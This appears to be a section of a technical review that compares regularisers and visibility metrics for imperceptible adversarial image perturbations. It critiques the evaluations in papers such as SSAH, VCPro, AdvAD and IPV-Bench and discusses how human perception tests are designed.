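In *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued that people notice changes to an image's basic structure more readily than changes to its fine detail. Their attack, SSAH, therefore penalises changes to low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes, but not changes to high frequencies.

It separates the two with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into one coarse component and three components of fine detail. With the Haar wavelet that Luo and colleagues used, keeping only the coarse component amounts to replacing every 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average. If A(x) is the result, the full objective is

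the embedding loss + 0.1 × ‖A(x) − A(x + δ)‖₁.

The embedding loss compares the altered image's cosine similarity to its source with its cosine similarity to the least similar other image in the batch. The optimiser lowers the first and raises the second, and the loss cannot fall below zero. In its simplest form, the loss reaches zero when the altered image is no more similar to its source than to the other image.

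Luo and colleagues then weighted the similarities so that the attack would stop sooner. Suppose the altered image has a similarity of 0.5 to its source and 0.3 to the other image. The unweighted loss is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the attack continues. Their formula gives weights of 0.3 and 0.9, and the weighted difference is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.12. Negative values count as zero loss, so the attack stops. This weighting cut the average L2 norm on ImageNet from 3.12 to 2.34, but some of the reduction may reflect a smaller embedding displacement.

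Adding the low-frequency penalty to this attack had the following effect:

| Measure on ImageNet | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Images misclassified | 98.56% | 98.01% |
| L2 norm of the perturbation | 2.34 | 1.81 |
| Low-frequency change | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| FID | 4.63 | 3.90 |

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a network's features across two sets of images, here the originals and the altered copies. Lower values mean a closer match. The low-frequency measure is almost the same quantity that the penalty minimises, so its improvement is unsurprising.

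The comparison with and without the penalty was on equal terms, but the comparisons with other attacks were less even. SSAH had an FID of 3.90 and projected gradient descent had 45.51, but projected gradient descent had a budget of 8 levels and its objective did not reward using less. Luo and colleagues also say their perturbations had the lowest norms, although Carlini and Wagner's attack had a lower L2 norm on ImageNet, at 1.51.

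In the paper's examples, the penalty moved the perturbation towards edges and complex textures, but the formula doesn't require this. A checkerboard aligned with the 2 × 2 blocks leaves every block's average unchanged, so it adds no penalty even in a clear sky.

### Protecting selected regions

*Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations*, by Mi, Tang and colleagues, combines a similar low-frequency penalty with a choice of which region to perturb. Its tool, VCPro, protects photographs of a person from being used to fine-tune an image generator that would produce fake pictures of them. These generators are diffusion models, which create images by repeatedly removing noise, so VCPro's loss is the generator's error in predicting noise rather than a distance between embeddings.

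The user masks the region to protect, such as a face. The objective raises the error inside the mask, lowers it outside, and penalises low-frequency changes to the photograph. The mask restricts where the objective rewards errors but not which pixels can change, so the background can still be altered slightly.

Mi and colleagues compared VCPro with Anti-DreamBooth, an earlier tool that protects the whole photograph, at the same budget of 8 levels. They then used one fine-tuning method, Textual Inversion, on the protected photographs and scored the images it generated. Lower scores mean worse generated images, and so stronger protection:

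| Version | FID of protected photographs | Quality of whole generated image | Quality of generated face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 3.61 | 0.24 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 96.2 | 1.18 | 0.05 |
| With region loss only | 68.2 | 1.62 | 0.03 |
| With low-frequency penalty only | 30.1 | 2.52 | 0.17 |
| VCPro (both) | 27.0 | 2.31 | 0.03 |

Most of the reported fall in FID, from 96.24 to 27.04, came from the low-frequency penalty and the accompanying switch to a search for the least visible perturbation that still works. On their own, these changes weakened protection of the face, but the region loss restored it. VCPro protected the rest of the picture less well, with the score for the whole generated image rising from 1.18 to 2.31. With DreamBooth, a more thorough fine-tuning method, that score rose from 1.03 to 2.06.

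The perturbations differed in size despite the equal budget. The peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 32.4 to 35.3 decibels, which means the root-mean-square change fell from about 6.1 levels to 4.4. Some of the improvement in appearance therefore came from smaller changes rather than better-placed ones.

On one face collection, viewers preferred photographs protected with VCPro to those protected with Anti-DreamBooth in 88% of comparisons. But they preferred the unprotected photographs to VCPro's in 64% and rated the two equal in 25%, so VCPro's perturbations were still often visible.

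### How the alternatives compare with TV

The table lists the computation each constraint adds, what the constraint tends to leave visible, and the attack's outcome. A test counts as equal if the researchers changed only the constraint or its weight.

| Constraint | Extra computation | What can stay visible | Effect on the attack | Equal test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | Differences between neighbours | Tints and soft blotches | Smartphone patch succeeded 56% of the time with TV, 48% without | Yes, but too small to be conclusive |
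| Graph smoothing | 205 seconds per image, up from 47 | Tints, and noise in texture | 99% success with and without, on Inception v3 | Yes |
| LPIPS penalty | A pass through another network at every step | Spots and altered skin texture | Amazon matched 17.2% at the higher weight, 2.4% at the lower | Yes |
| Low-frequency penalty | About 7% more time | Fine grain | 98.0% success with the penalty, 98.6% without | Yes |
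| Region loss with low-frequency penalty | A mask for each photograph | Changes that viewers still often notice | Similar protection of the face, weaker elsewhere | Same budget, different goals |

None of the studies of the alternatives includes TV as a baseline, so the rows can't be ranked against one another. The studies also report success or recognition rates, not how much embedding displacement remains at equal visibility. The unchanged success rates for graph smoothing and the low-frequency penalty are weak evidence about the remaining displacement, because even a modest displacement can change a classifier's label.

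LPIPS is the only one of these penalties that depends on another neural network, and an optimiser may find changes that people see easily but LPIPS penalises only lightly. SSIM, TV, graph smoothing and the wavelet penalty are fixed calculations on pixels, so they are easier to reproduce but no more certain to match what people see.

### Why low-frequency limits and TV conflict

TV penalises fine detail and ignores uniform tints, while SSAH's penalty does the reverse. Four perturbations of a 4 × 4 grey image, each changing every pixel by 8 levels, show the conflict:

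| Perturbation | Anisotropic TV | Low-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 384 | 0 |
| Four identical rows of (8, −8, −8, 8) | 128 | 0 |
| Left half +8, right half −8 | 64 | 128 |
| Uniform tint | 0 | 128 |

Using both penalties doesn't produce a perturbation that is both smooth and free of low frequencies. If every 2 × 2 block keeps its average, any increase within a block needs a matching decrease, so neighbouring pixels must differ. The anisotropic TV is then at least the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The striped rows in the table are exactly at this limit, since both quantities equal 128. Once a perturbation reaches this limit, the optimiser can reduce TV only by making it fainter, which also reduces the displacement.

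Each penalty captures part of what makes a change visible. People are most sensitive to patterns that repeat roughly 2 to 5 times per degree of visual angle. On an ordinary desktop monitor viewed from 60 cm, one degree covers about 40 pixels. Stripes one pixel wide repeat 20 times per degree, so they are hard to see, but after fourfold enlargement they repeat 5 times per degree and become much easier to see. A low-frequency limit therefore suits images that people view at full size or smaller, while TV guards better against grain that shows when someone zooms in.

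The choice between them can also depend on later processing, since halving an image's resolution by averaging removes the fine patterns that SSAH's penalty allows but mostly preserves the broad ones that TV allows.

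## How visibility and displacement are evaluated together

Suppose an attack with a total-variation (TV) penalty changes the label of 90% of photographs at an average LPIPS of 0.05, while an attack with a low-frequency penalty changes 80% at 0.03. These figures don't show which penalty is better, because the TV attack succeeds more often but the other is less visible. Both figures for each attack also depend on the penalty's weight. If a heavier TV penalty lowered LPIPS to 0.03, TV would be the better choice if its success rate fell only to 85%, but the worse one if it fell to 70%.

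### Matched comparisons and trade-off curves

A comparison at equal displacement sets a target, such as a cosine gain of 0.5, and runs each attack until it reaches that target. The better regulariser produces images that look less altered. Photographs on which an attack never reaches the target have to count against its regulariser. Leaving them out would favour regularisers that fail on the hardest photographs, which probably need the most visible changes.

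To compare attacks at equal visibility, the experimenter fixes a level of visible change and measures the displacement each attack achieves at that level. The experimenter can find λ for each photograph by bisection. If λ = 1 gives too much visible change and λ = 2 gives too little, the next value to test is 1.5, and so on. Matching each photograph separately matters because the same λ smooths some perturbations much more than others.

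Either comparison covers only one point, and the ranking can reverse elsewhere. These invented figures give the cosine gain of two attacks at three levels of visibility:

| Viewers who pick out the altered image (50% is guessing) | Boxes only | Boxes and TV, fixed λ |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 65% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Here the total-variation constraint helps when the change has to be nearly invisible and hurts when viewers may notice it. Testing only at 55% would lead to the opposite conclusion from testing only at 80%.

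To draw the full trade-off curve, the experimenter tries four values of the budget ε and six of λ, including 0, for a total of 24 runs per photograph. The experimenter discards any run that another run beats on both displacement and visibility, and the remaining runs form the curve. Because λ = 0 is one of the options, adding TV cannot lower this curve if the optimiser works perfectly. The experiment is useful for showing whether the best runs have λ above 0, and by how much they beat the others. Picking the best of 24 runs also makes the result look better than it is, so the experimenter should choose the settings on one set of photographs and report figures from another.

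The photographs, targets, encoder, number of steps and tuning effort must stay the same when constraints are compared. If a penalty slows the optimiser, a second comparison that runs each attack until its loss levels off can show whether the penalty reduces the final displacement or only delays it. Visibility and displacement should both be measured on the saved 8-bit file, since rounding changes the embedding as well as the picture.

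### PSNR and the arrangement of changes

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the visibility score that attack papers report most routinely. For 8-bit images it is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / r),

where r is the root-mean-square change per pixel value. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. Halving every change adds about 6 dB.

A checkerboard of ±8 levels has an RMS change of r = 8, so its PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/8), or about 30.1 dB. Raising the left half of an image by 8 and lowering the right half by 8 gives the same PSNR, as does a uniform tint of 8. PSNR depends only on the perturbation's L2 norm and the image size, so it does not change when a TV constraint turns grain into a smooth pattern with the same L2 norm.

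*Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025) gives 30 to 50 dB as the typical range for satisfactory quality. The checkerboard is barely within that range, although it would be visible as grain in a clear sky.

Averaging PSNR over a set of images can also hide bad results. If one image has a PSNR of 30 dB and another 50 dB, the average is 40 dB, which corresponds to a change of about 2.6 levels. The actual changes are about 8 and 0.8 levels, and the damage to the first image might be visible.

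### How well the metrics match human judgement

Researchers have often chosen a visibility measure out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used Lp norms on pixels. Half of those did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. Based on its experiments with people, the paper cautions against using Lp norms, SSIM or neural-network features to define a small change.

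Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether images with equally small norms look equally similar to people. They recruited 399 participants online and asked each to label 25 small images. Some participants saw the originals, some saw ordinary adversarial examples, and some saw images altered by about the same amount but designed to mislead people too. The average accuracy was:

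| Norm and size of the change | Originals | Ordinary adversarial | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L2 result is the most relevant to regularisation. The changes in both sets of images had the same L2 norm and therefore the same PSNR, about 19 dB. Sharif and colleagues started the ordinary attack from an image with high SSIM to the original and the misleading attack from one with low SSIM. Accuracy differed by 32 percentage points, so the arrangement of the changes strongly affected it.

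The changes were large, and the images were only 32 × 32 pixels. An L2 norm of 6 is a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels, and an L-infinity norm of 0.1 is a budget of about 25 levels. The experiment doesn't show that a budget of 8 levels can change what people see in an ordinary photograph.

SSIM separated the two L2 sets, but Sharif and colleagues found cases where it fails. Two photographs of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it. A slightly rotated or shifted picture of a horse scored 0.36 against the original, although the two looked alike.

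In 2016, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult addressed the problem with shifted images in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, which introduced the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS). PASS first aligns the altered image with the original by shifting, rotating, stretching or tilting it, and then computes SSIM. A slightly rotated copy can therefore score close to 1. A perturbation that only adds grain or a soft pattern leaves little to align, so PASS should be close to plain SSIM.

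Rozsa and colleagues describe PASS as more consistent with human perception than Lp norms, but they did not test it with human viewers. They show eight adversarial copies of a goldfish photograph, with PASS scores from 0.341 to 0.997. The L-infinity norm orders the copies quite differently from PASS, but the L2 norm gives the same order apart from one tie, so these examples give no reason to prefer PASS to L2.

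Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked people directly how visible adversarial changes were. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, which made 360 altered images. Eighteen people saw each one beside its original, in a room with controlled lighting, and rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The rank correlation between each measure and the average ratings, ignoring sign, was:

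| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| L2 norm | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that Lp norms are unsuitable and that image-quality metrics are a good alternative. Their results support this for L-infinity, but L2 ranked the images better than SSIM did. L2 gave the same ranking as PSNR, as it must when all the images are the same size.

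The correlations for L2 and PSNR are probably high because the changes in the test ranged from invisible to very annoying, and almost any measure of size would distinguish those extremes. None of the six attacks had a smoothness penalty, so the test barely covered the case that matters for TV, where two perturbations have the same size but different textures.

Perceptual metrics do worse when all the changes are close to invisible. In *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023), viewers saw two pairs of images at a time, each with an original and a slightly noisy copy, and chose the pair whose images were more alike. Over more than 2,000 judgements, one observer's scores correlated at about 0.92 with the others', while the perceptual metrics reached only 0.7 to 0.8.

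LPIPS is better supported than most metrics. Its weights come from human comparisons of a large and varied collection of image pairs, as *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that LPIPS is a good substitute for human vision even without those weights. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations could often reverse which of two images LPIPS and similar metrics rated as closer to a third.

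A fixed LPIPS threshold is weak evidence of invisibility. *T-MLA* (2025) reports scores well below 0.01, which it calls a widely accepted visibility threshold, and treats them as confirmation that its perturbations are invisible. *RAID* (2025) interprets LPIPS more cautiously, stating that even a low value shows only low measured distortion. Its images have an average LPIPS of 0.09 at a budget of 8 levels, 0.24 at 16 and 0.40 at 32.

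### Optimising the metric that is reported

A metric that tracks human judgement on ordinary images can stop doing so once an attack optimises it. The optimiser can lower the score either by making the change harder to see or by exploiting errors in the metric. When it exploits errors, the reported score improves more than the image does.

*E-LPIPS* (2019) gave an extreme example of this. It measured the LPIPS distance between a source image and a slightly noisy copy, then moved the source as close as possible to an unrelated picture without exceeding that distance. The results looked very different from the source, even though their LPIPS distance from it was no greater than the noisy copy's.

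Measuring visibility with the same metric that an attack penalises biases comparisons between regularisers. If one attack penalises LPIPS and another penalises TV, reporting LPIPS favours the first and reporting TV(δ) favours the second. Box constraints give an embedding attack with an LPIPS penalty less freedom to exploit the metric, because they limit every pixel, but they don't remove the bias. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) limits its attack with SSIM and also uses SSIM to filter out low-quality adversarial images, so an image that exploits a weakness of SSIM can pass both checks.

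The same bias affects displacement when a paper measures it only on the encoder used in the loss. That is the right measurement for attacking that encoder, but users of a privacy tool also need results from encoders that the optimiser never used.

Scoring attacks on a metric that none of them optimised removes the most direct advantage one could have over the others. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of visibility because they can disagree and because an optimiser can exploit each of them. The nine scores are not independent evidence, because several of the measures compare similar features, and an image that scores misleadingly well on one may do so on others.

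Some of the nine are no-reference metrics, which rate an image without comparing it with the original. In *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of invisible watermarks, the HiDDeN method had moderate PSNR and SSIM but the lowest score of any method on CLIP-IQA, a no-reference metric, which suggests artifacts that PSNR and SSIM missed. However, a no-reference metric can give a high score to a clean-looking image that differs greatly from the original.

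When visibility metrics disagree, only human viewers can settle which one is right. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a privacy tool that hides much of its perturbation in colour. Of the six versions and methods compared, the tool had the worst SSIM, at 0.80, but the third-best LPIPS, at 0.200. The paper argues, plausibly, that PSNR and SSIM penalise colour changes that people hardly notice.

### Tests with people

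A human test can address three separate claims, and each needs its own task:

- *The change cannot be detected.* Viewers see the original and the altered image and try to tell which is which.
- *The image looks natural.* Viewers see one image alone and judge whether someone has altered it.
- *The change does not affect what people see.* Viewers name the object or person in the image.

A faint warm tint over a photograph of a dog can be easy to see beside the original, yet look natural on its own and leave the dog recognisable. Sharif and colleagues tested only whether people still gave the right label, so their participants could have noticed heavy grain and still answered correctly.

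The most direct test of detection is a two-way forced choice. The viewer sees the original and altered images in random order and picks the altered one, so guessing is right 50% of the time. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) used this design to find where distortions become visible. Five observers judged each of 20 distortion strengths 15 times, making 1,500 choices in all. Accuracy rises with distortion strength from chance to nearly 100%, and the experimenter reads the threshold from this curve.

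A score near 50% is convincing only if the test was large enough. With 100 independent choices, a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 60%. With 1,000 choices, the range is about 47% to 53%. Repeated choices by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is usually greater.

When viewers choose between two images, adding a "no difference" option lowers the accuracy expected from random guessing from one half to one third. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of face photographs at each of three budgets, with an original and a perturbed copy in every pair. The volunteers could choose the first image, the second, or "both images are the same". In one result they were right 35% of the time, which the paper calls identical to chance for a task with three choices.

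That interpretation holds only for volunteers who picked among the three answers at random. "The same" was never correct, so a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would have scored 0%. If everyone who saw no difference chose that answer, 35% accuracy would mean that viewers found the perturbation in about a third of the pairs. Removing the third option, or including some identical pairs, would have made the result easier to interpret.

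A test of whether altered images look natural should not show them beside their originals. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), a study of a face-protection tool, each participant saw 25 originals and 75 altered photographs, one at a time, on a 27-inch screen. Each image appeared for 2 seconds, followed by 10 seconds to rate its artifacts from 1 to 5. Ratings of the originals give a baseline for the artifacts people report without any perturbation.

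In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to define when an attack passes. The average rating of its images must be within a set tolerance (they used 0.2 points) of the average for real images. This requires evidence that the two averages are close. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because that could result from having too few participants. They also screened participants for colour blindness and checked their understanding of the task.

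In a study of 346 participants, all six attacks tested failed to look natural. Three of them change colours and three use diffusion models to alter the picture. The result shows that attacks designed to look natural need testing on people. It is not evidence that bounded perturbations look unnatural, because none of the six attacks has a pixel budget.

How images are displayed can affect which regulariser performs better. Letting viewers zoom in exposes fine grain, which favours TV over a low-frequency limit, while showing images below full size hides the grain and favours the low-frequency limit. Fezza and colleagues seated viewers about seven picture heights away. At that distance, one degree of vision covers at least 36 image pixels, which makes the finest grain hard to see.

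Viewing time also affects whether people notice a perturbation. Two seconds is realistic for someone scrolling through photographs, but it is a lenient test of the claim that nobody can detect the change. A study should state the viewing time and distance, the screen, the image size and whether viewers could zoom.

Paired comparisons are often more efficient than separate ratings for ranking two regularisers. The viewer sees the original image with two altered versions and picks the one that looks closer to the original. If both versions have the same embedding displacement, the regulariser whose version is picked more often makes the less visible change for that displacement.

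### AdvAD's sweep of settings

*AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) came closer to giving a trade-off curve than most attack papers. Its method uses the step-by-step structure of diffusion models but needs no network beyond the classifier under attack. It starts from the source image mixed with noise and removes the noise over T steps, adjusting the noise slightly at each step so that the final image fools the classifier. A limit on these adjustments keeps the final image within a pixel budget, and using more steps makes the changes fainter.

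The researchers varied T on 1,000 images at a budget of 8 levels. In the table, "transfer" is the average share of images that fooled three other classifiers. PerC-AL is an earlier attack that uses colour differences to hide its changes, SSAH is the low-frequency attack of Luo and colleagues, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is the ordinary attack.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Transfer | L2 norm | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
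|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD, 1,000 steps | 99.7% | 18.7% | 1.06 | 51.8 | 0.0005 |
| AdvAD, 100 steps | 100% | 22.8% | 1.97 | 46.0 | 0.0026 |
| AdvAD, 10 steps | 100% | 41.6% | 7.21 | 34.6 | 0.0547 |
| PerC-AL | 98.8% | 21.2% | 2.05 | 46.4 | 0.0029 |
| SSAH | 99.7% | 16.2% | 2.65 | 43.7 | 0.0021 |
| PGD | 98.6% | 38.0% | 8.17 | 33.5 | 0.0517 |

Success on ResNet-50 was almost constant while the L2 norm grew nearly sevenfold, but the larger perturbations transferred to more classifiers. Measuring success on ResNet-50 alone would therefore miss this benefit of more visible perturbations. Embedding displacement would be even more informative, since it can keep changing after the label has flipped.

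PSNR and LPIPS also rank some attacks differently by visibility. PerC-AL has a better PSNR than SSAH but a worse LPIPS. AdvAD with 10 steps likewise has a better PSNR than PGD but a worse LPIPS.

In a second sweep, Li, He and colleagues kept T at 1,000 and lowered the budget from 8 levels to 1. Success fell from 99.7% to 87.4%, and PSNR rose from 51.8 to 57.9 dB. The L2 norm fell by only 38%, although the budget fell by 88%, so most pixels had been well inside the larger box. PGD had the same 8-level budget as AdvAD but nearly eight times the L2 norm at 1,000 steps, so comparing two attacks at equal budgets does not compare them at equal visibility.

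Li, He and colleagues plotted transfer against imperceptibility and found that every rival attack fell below AdvAD's curve. But they plotted each rival attack only at its default settings. Varying those settings would produce a curve for each attack, and some of those curves might cross AdvAD's.

A more extreme version, AdvAD-X, fooled ResNet-50 every time at 63.6 dB, but the researchers fed its fractional pixel values directly to the network. Its average L2 norm of 0.34 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.2 of an 8-bit level, so rounding would largely erase it. The 63.6 dB is therefore not comparable with results from saved files, unlike the ordinary AdvAD figures, which come from rounded images.

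AdvAD has no smoothness penalty, so these results show how much an optimiser can shrink a perturbation without one, but not what TV contributes. A regulariser should count as helping only if it beats a well-optimised baseline. AdvAD's adjustments shrink as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, so its advantage might be smaller in an attack that has to match an embedding.

### IPV-Bench's joint scores

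Privacy tools need the same two-sided evaluation. *IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools that perturb photographs to stop software from turning them into convincing fake videos. The test used 500 images, 100 each of faces, artworks, landscapes, objects and animals, and gave every tool a perturbation budget of 16 levels. The baseline was uniform random noise with the same budget.

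They measured disruption mainly with Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of videos made from protected and unprotected images. A higher value means more disruption. Because FVD varies by chance, they also compared random resamples of the unprotected videos with each other and took the 95th percentile as a noise floor. Results for two of the four video generators were:

| Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | FVD on Wan | FVD on SVD |
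|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 31.9 | 0.819 | 0.200 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Mist | 27.1 | 0.713 | 0.358 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| I2VGuard | 35.1 | 0.929 | 0.093 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| VGMShield | 31.8 | 0.812 | 0.243 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| EditShield | 34.3 | 0.870 | 0.180 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Random noise | 28.9 | 0.688 | 0.196 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Noise floor | – | – | – | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Across all four generators, only 4 of the 20 tool-generator combinations exceeded the floor, and all four are in this table. Random noise exceeded it on Wan and on a third generator, SkyReel, where none of the tools did. A tool's raw score can therefore look like protection when random noise would have scored as well.

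Li, Sheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity and disruption trade off, with Mist the most disruptive and the most visible. On Wan, this trade-off holds between Mist and I2VGuard, but not across all the tools. Only Mist disrupted the videos more than I2VGuard did. I2VGuard disrupted them more than random noise and the three other tools did, and its images scored better than theirs on all three visibility measures, so those tools could improve on both fidelity and disruption.

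The tools' perturbations differ in size even under a common budget. Their PSNR values correspond to root-mean-square changes ranging from about 4.5 levels for I2VGuard to 11.3 for Mist. This contradicts the paper's claim that a common budget makes the results reflect how each tool distributes its perturbation, not how large it is. Matching the tools on PSNR or LPIPS would have required a different budget for each.

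PSNR and LPIPS also rank some methods in opposite orders. Random noise had a lower PSNR than VGMShield, which suggests more visible change, but its LPIPS was better. Li, Sheng and colleagues did not use a panel of viewers to judge which metric was right.

The choice of images often affected visibility as much as the choice of method. Averaged over the methods, LPIPS was 0.17 on artworks and 0.27 on landscapes, and the five kinds of image ranked in the same order for every method. Dense texture, such as foliage, hid the perturbations better than smooth areas, such as clear sky. LPIPS scores from two papers with different image sets therefore can't be used to rank their regularisers.

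IPV-Bench tested each tool at one setting and didn't vary a TV penalty. It computed FVD on the finished videos, several stages after the image encoder, so a score below the noise floor could mean that the perturbation hardly moved the embedding, or that it moved the embedding and the generator produced a similar video anyway. Measuring the embedding shift in each open generator, using the same 500 saved images, would show which explanation is right.
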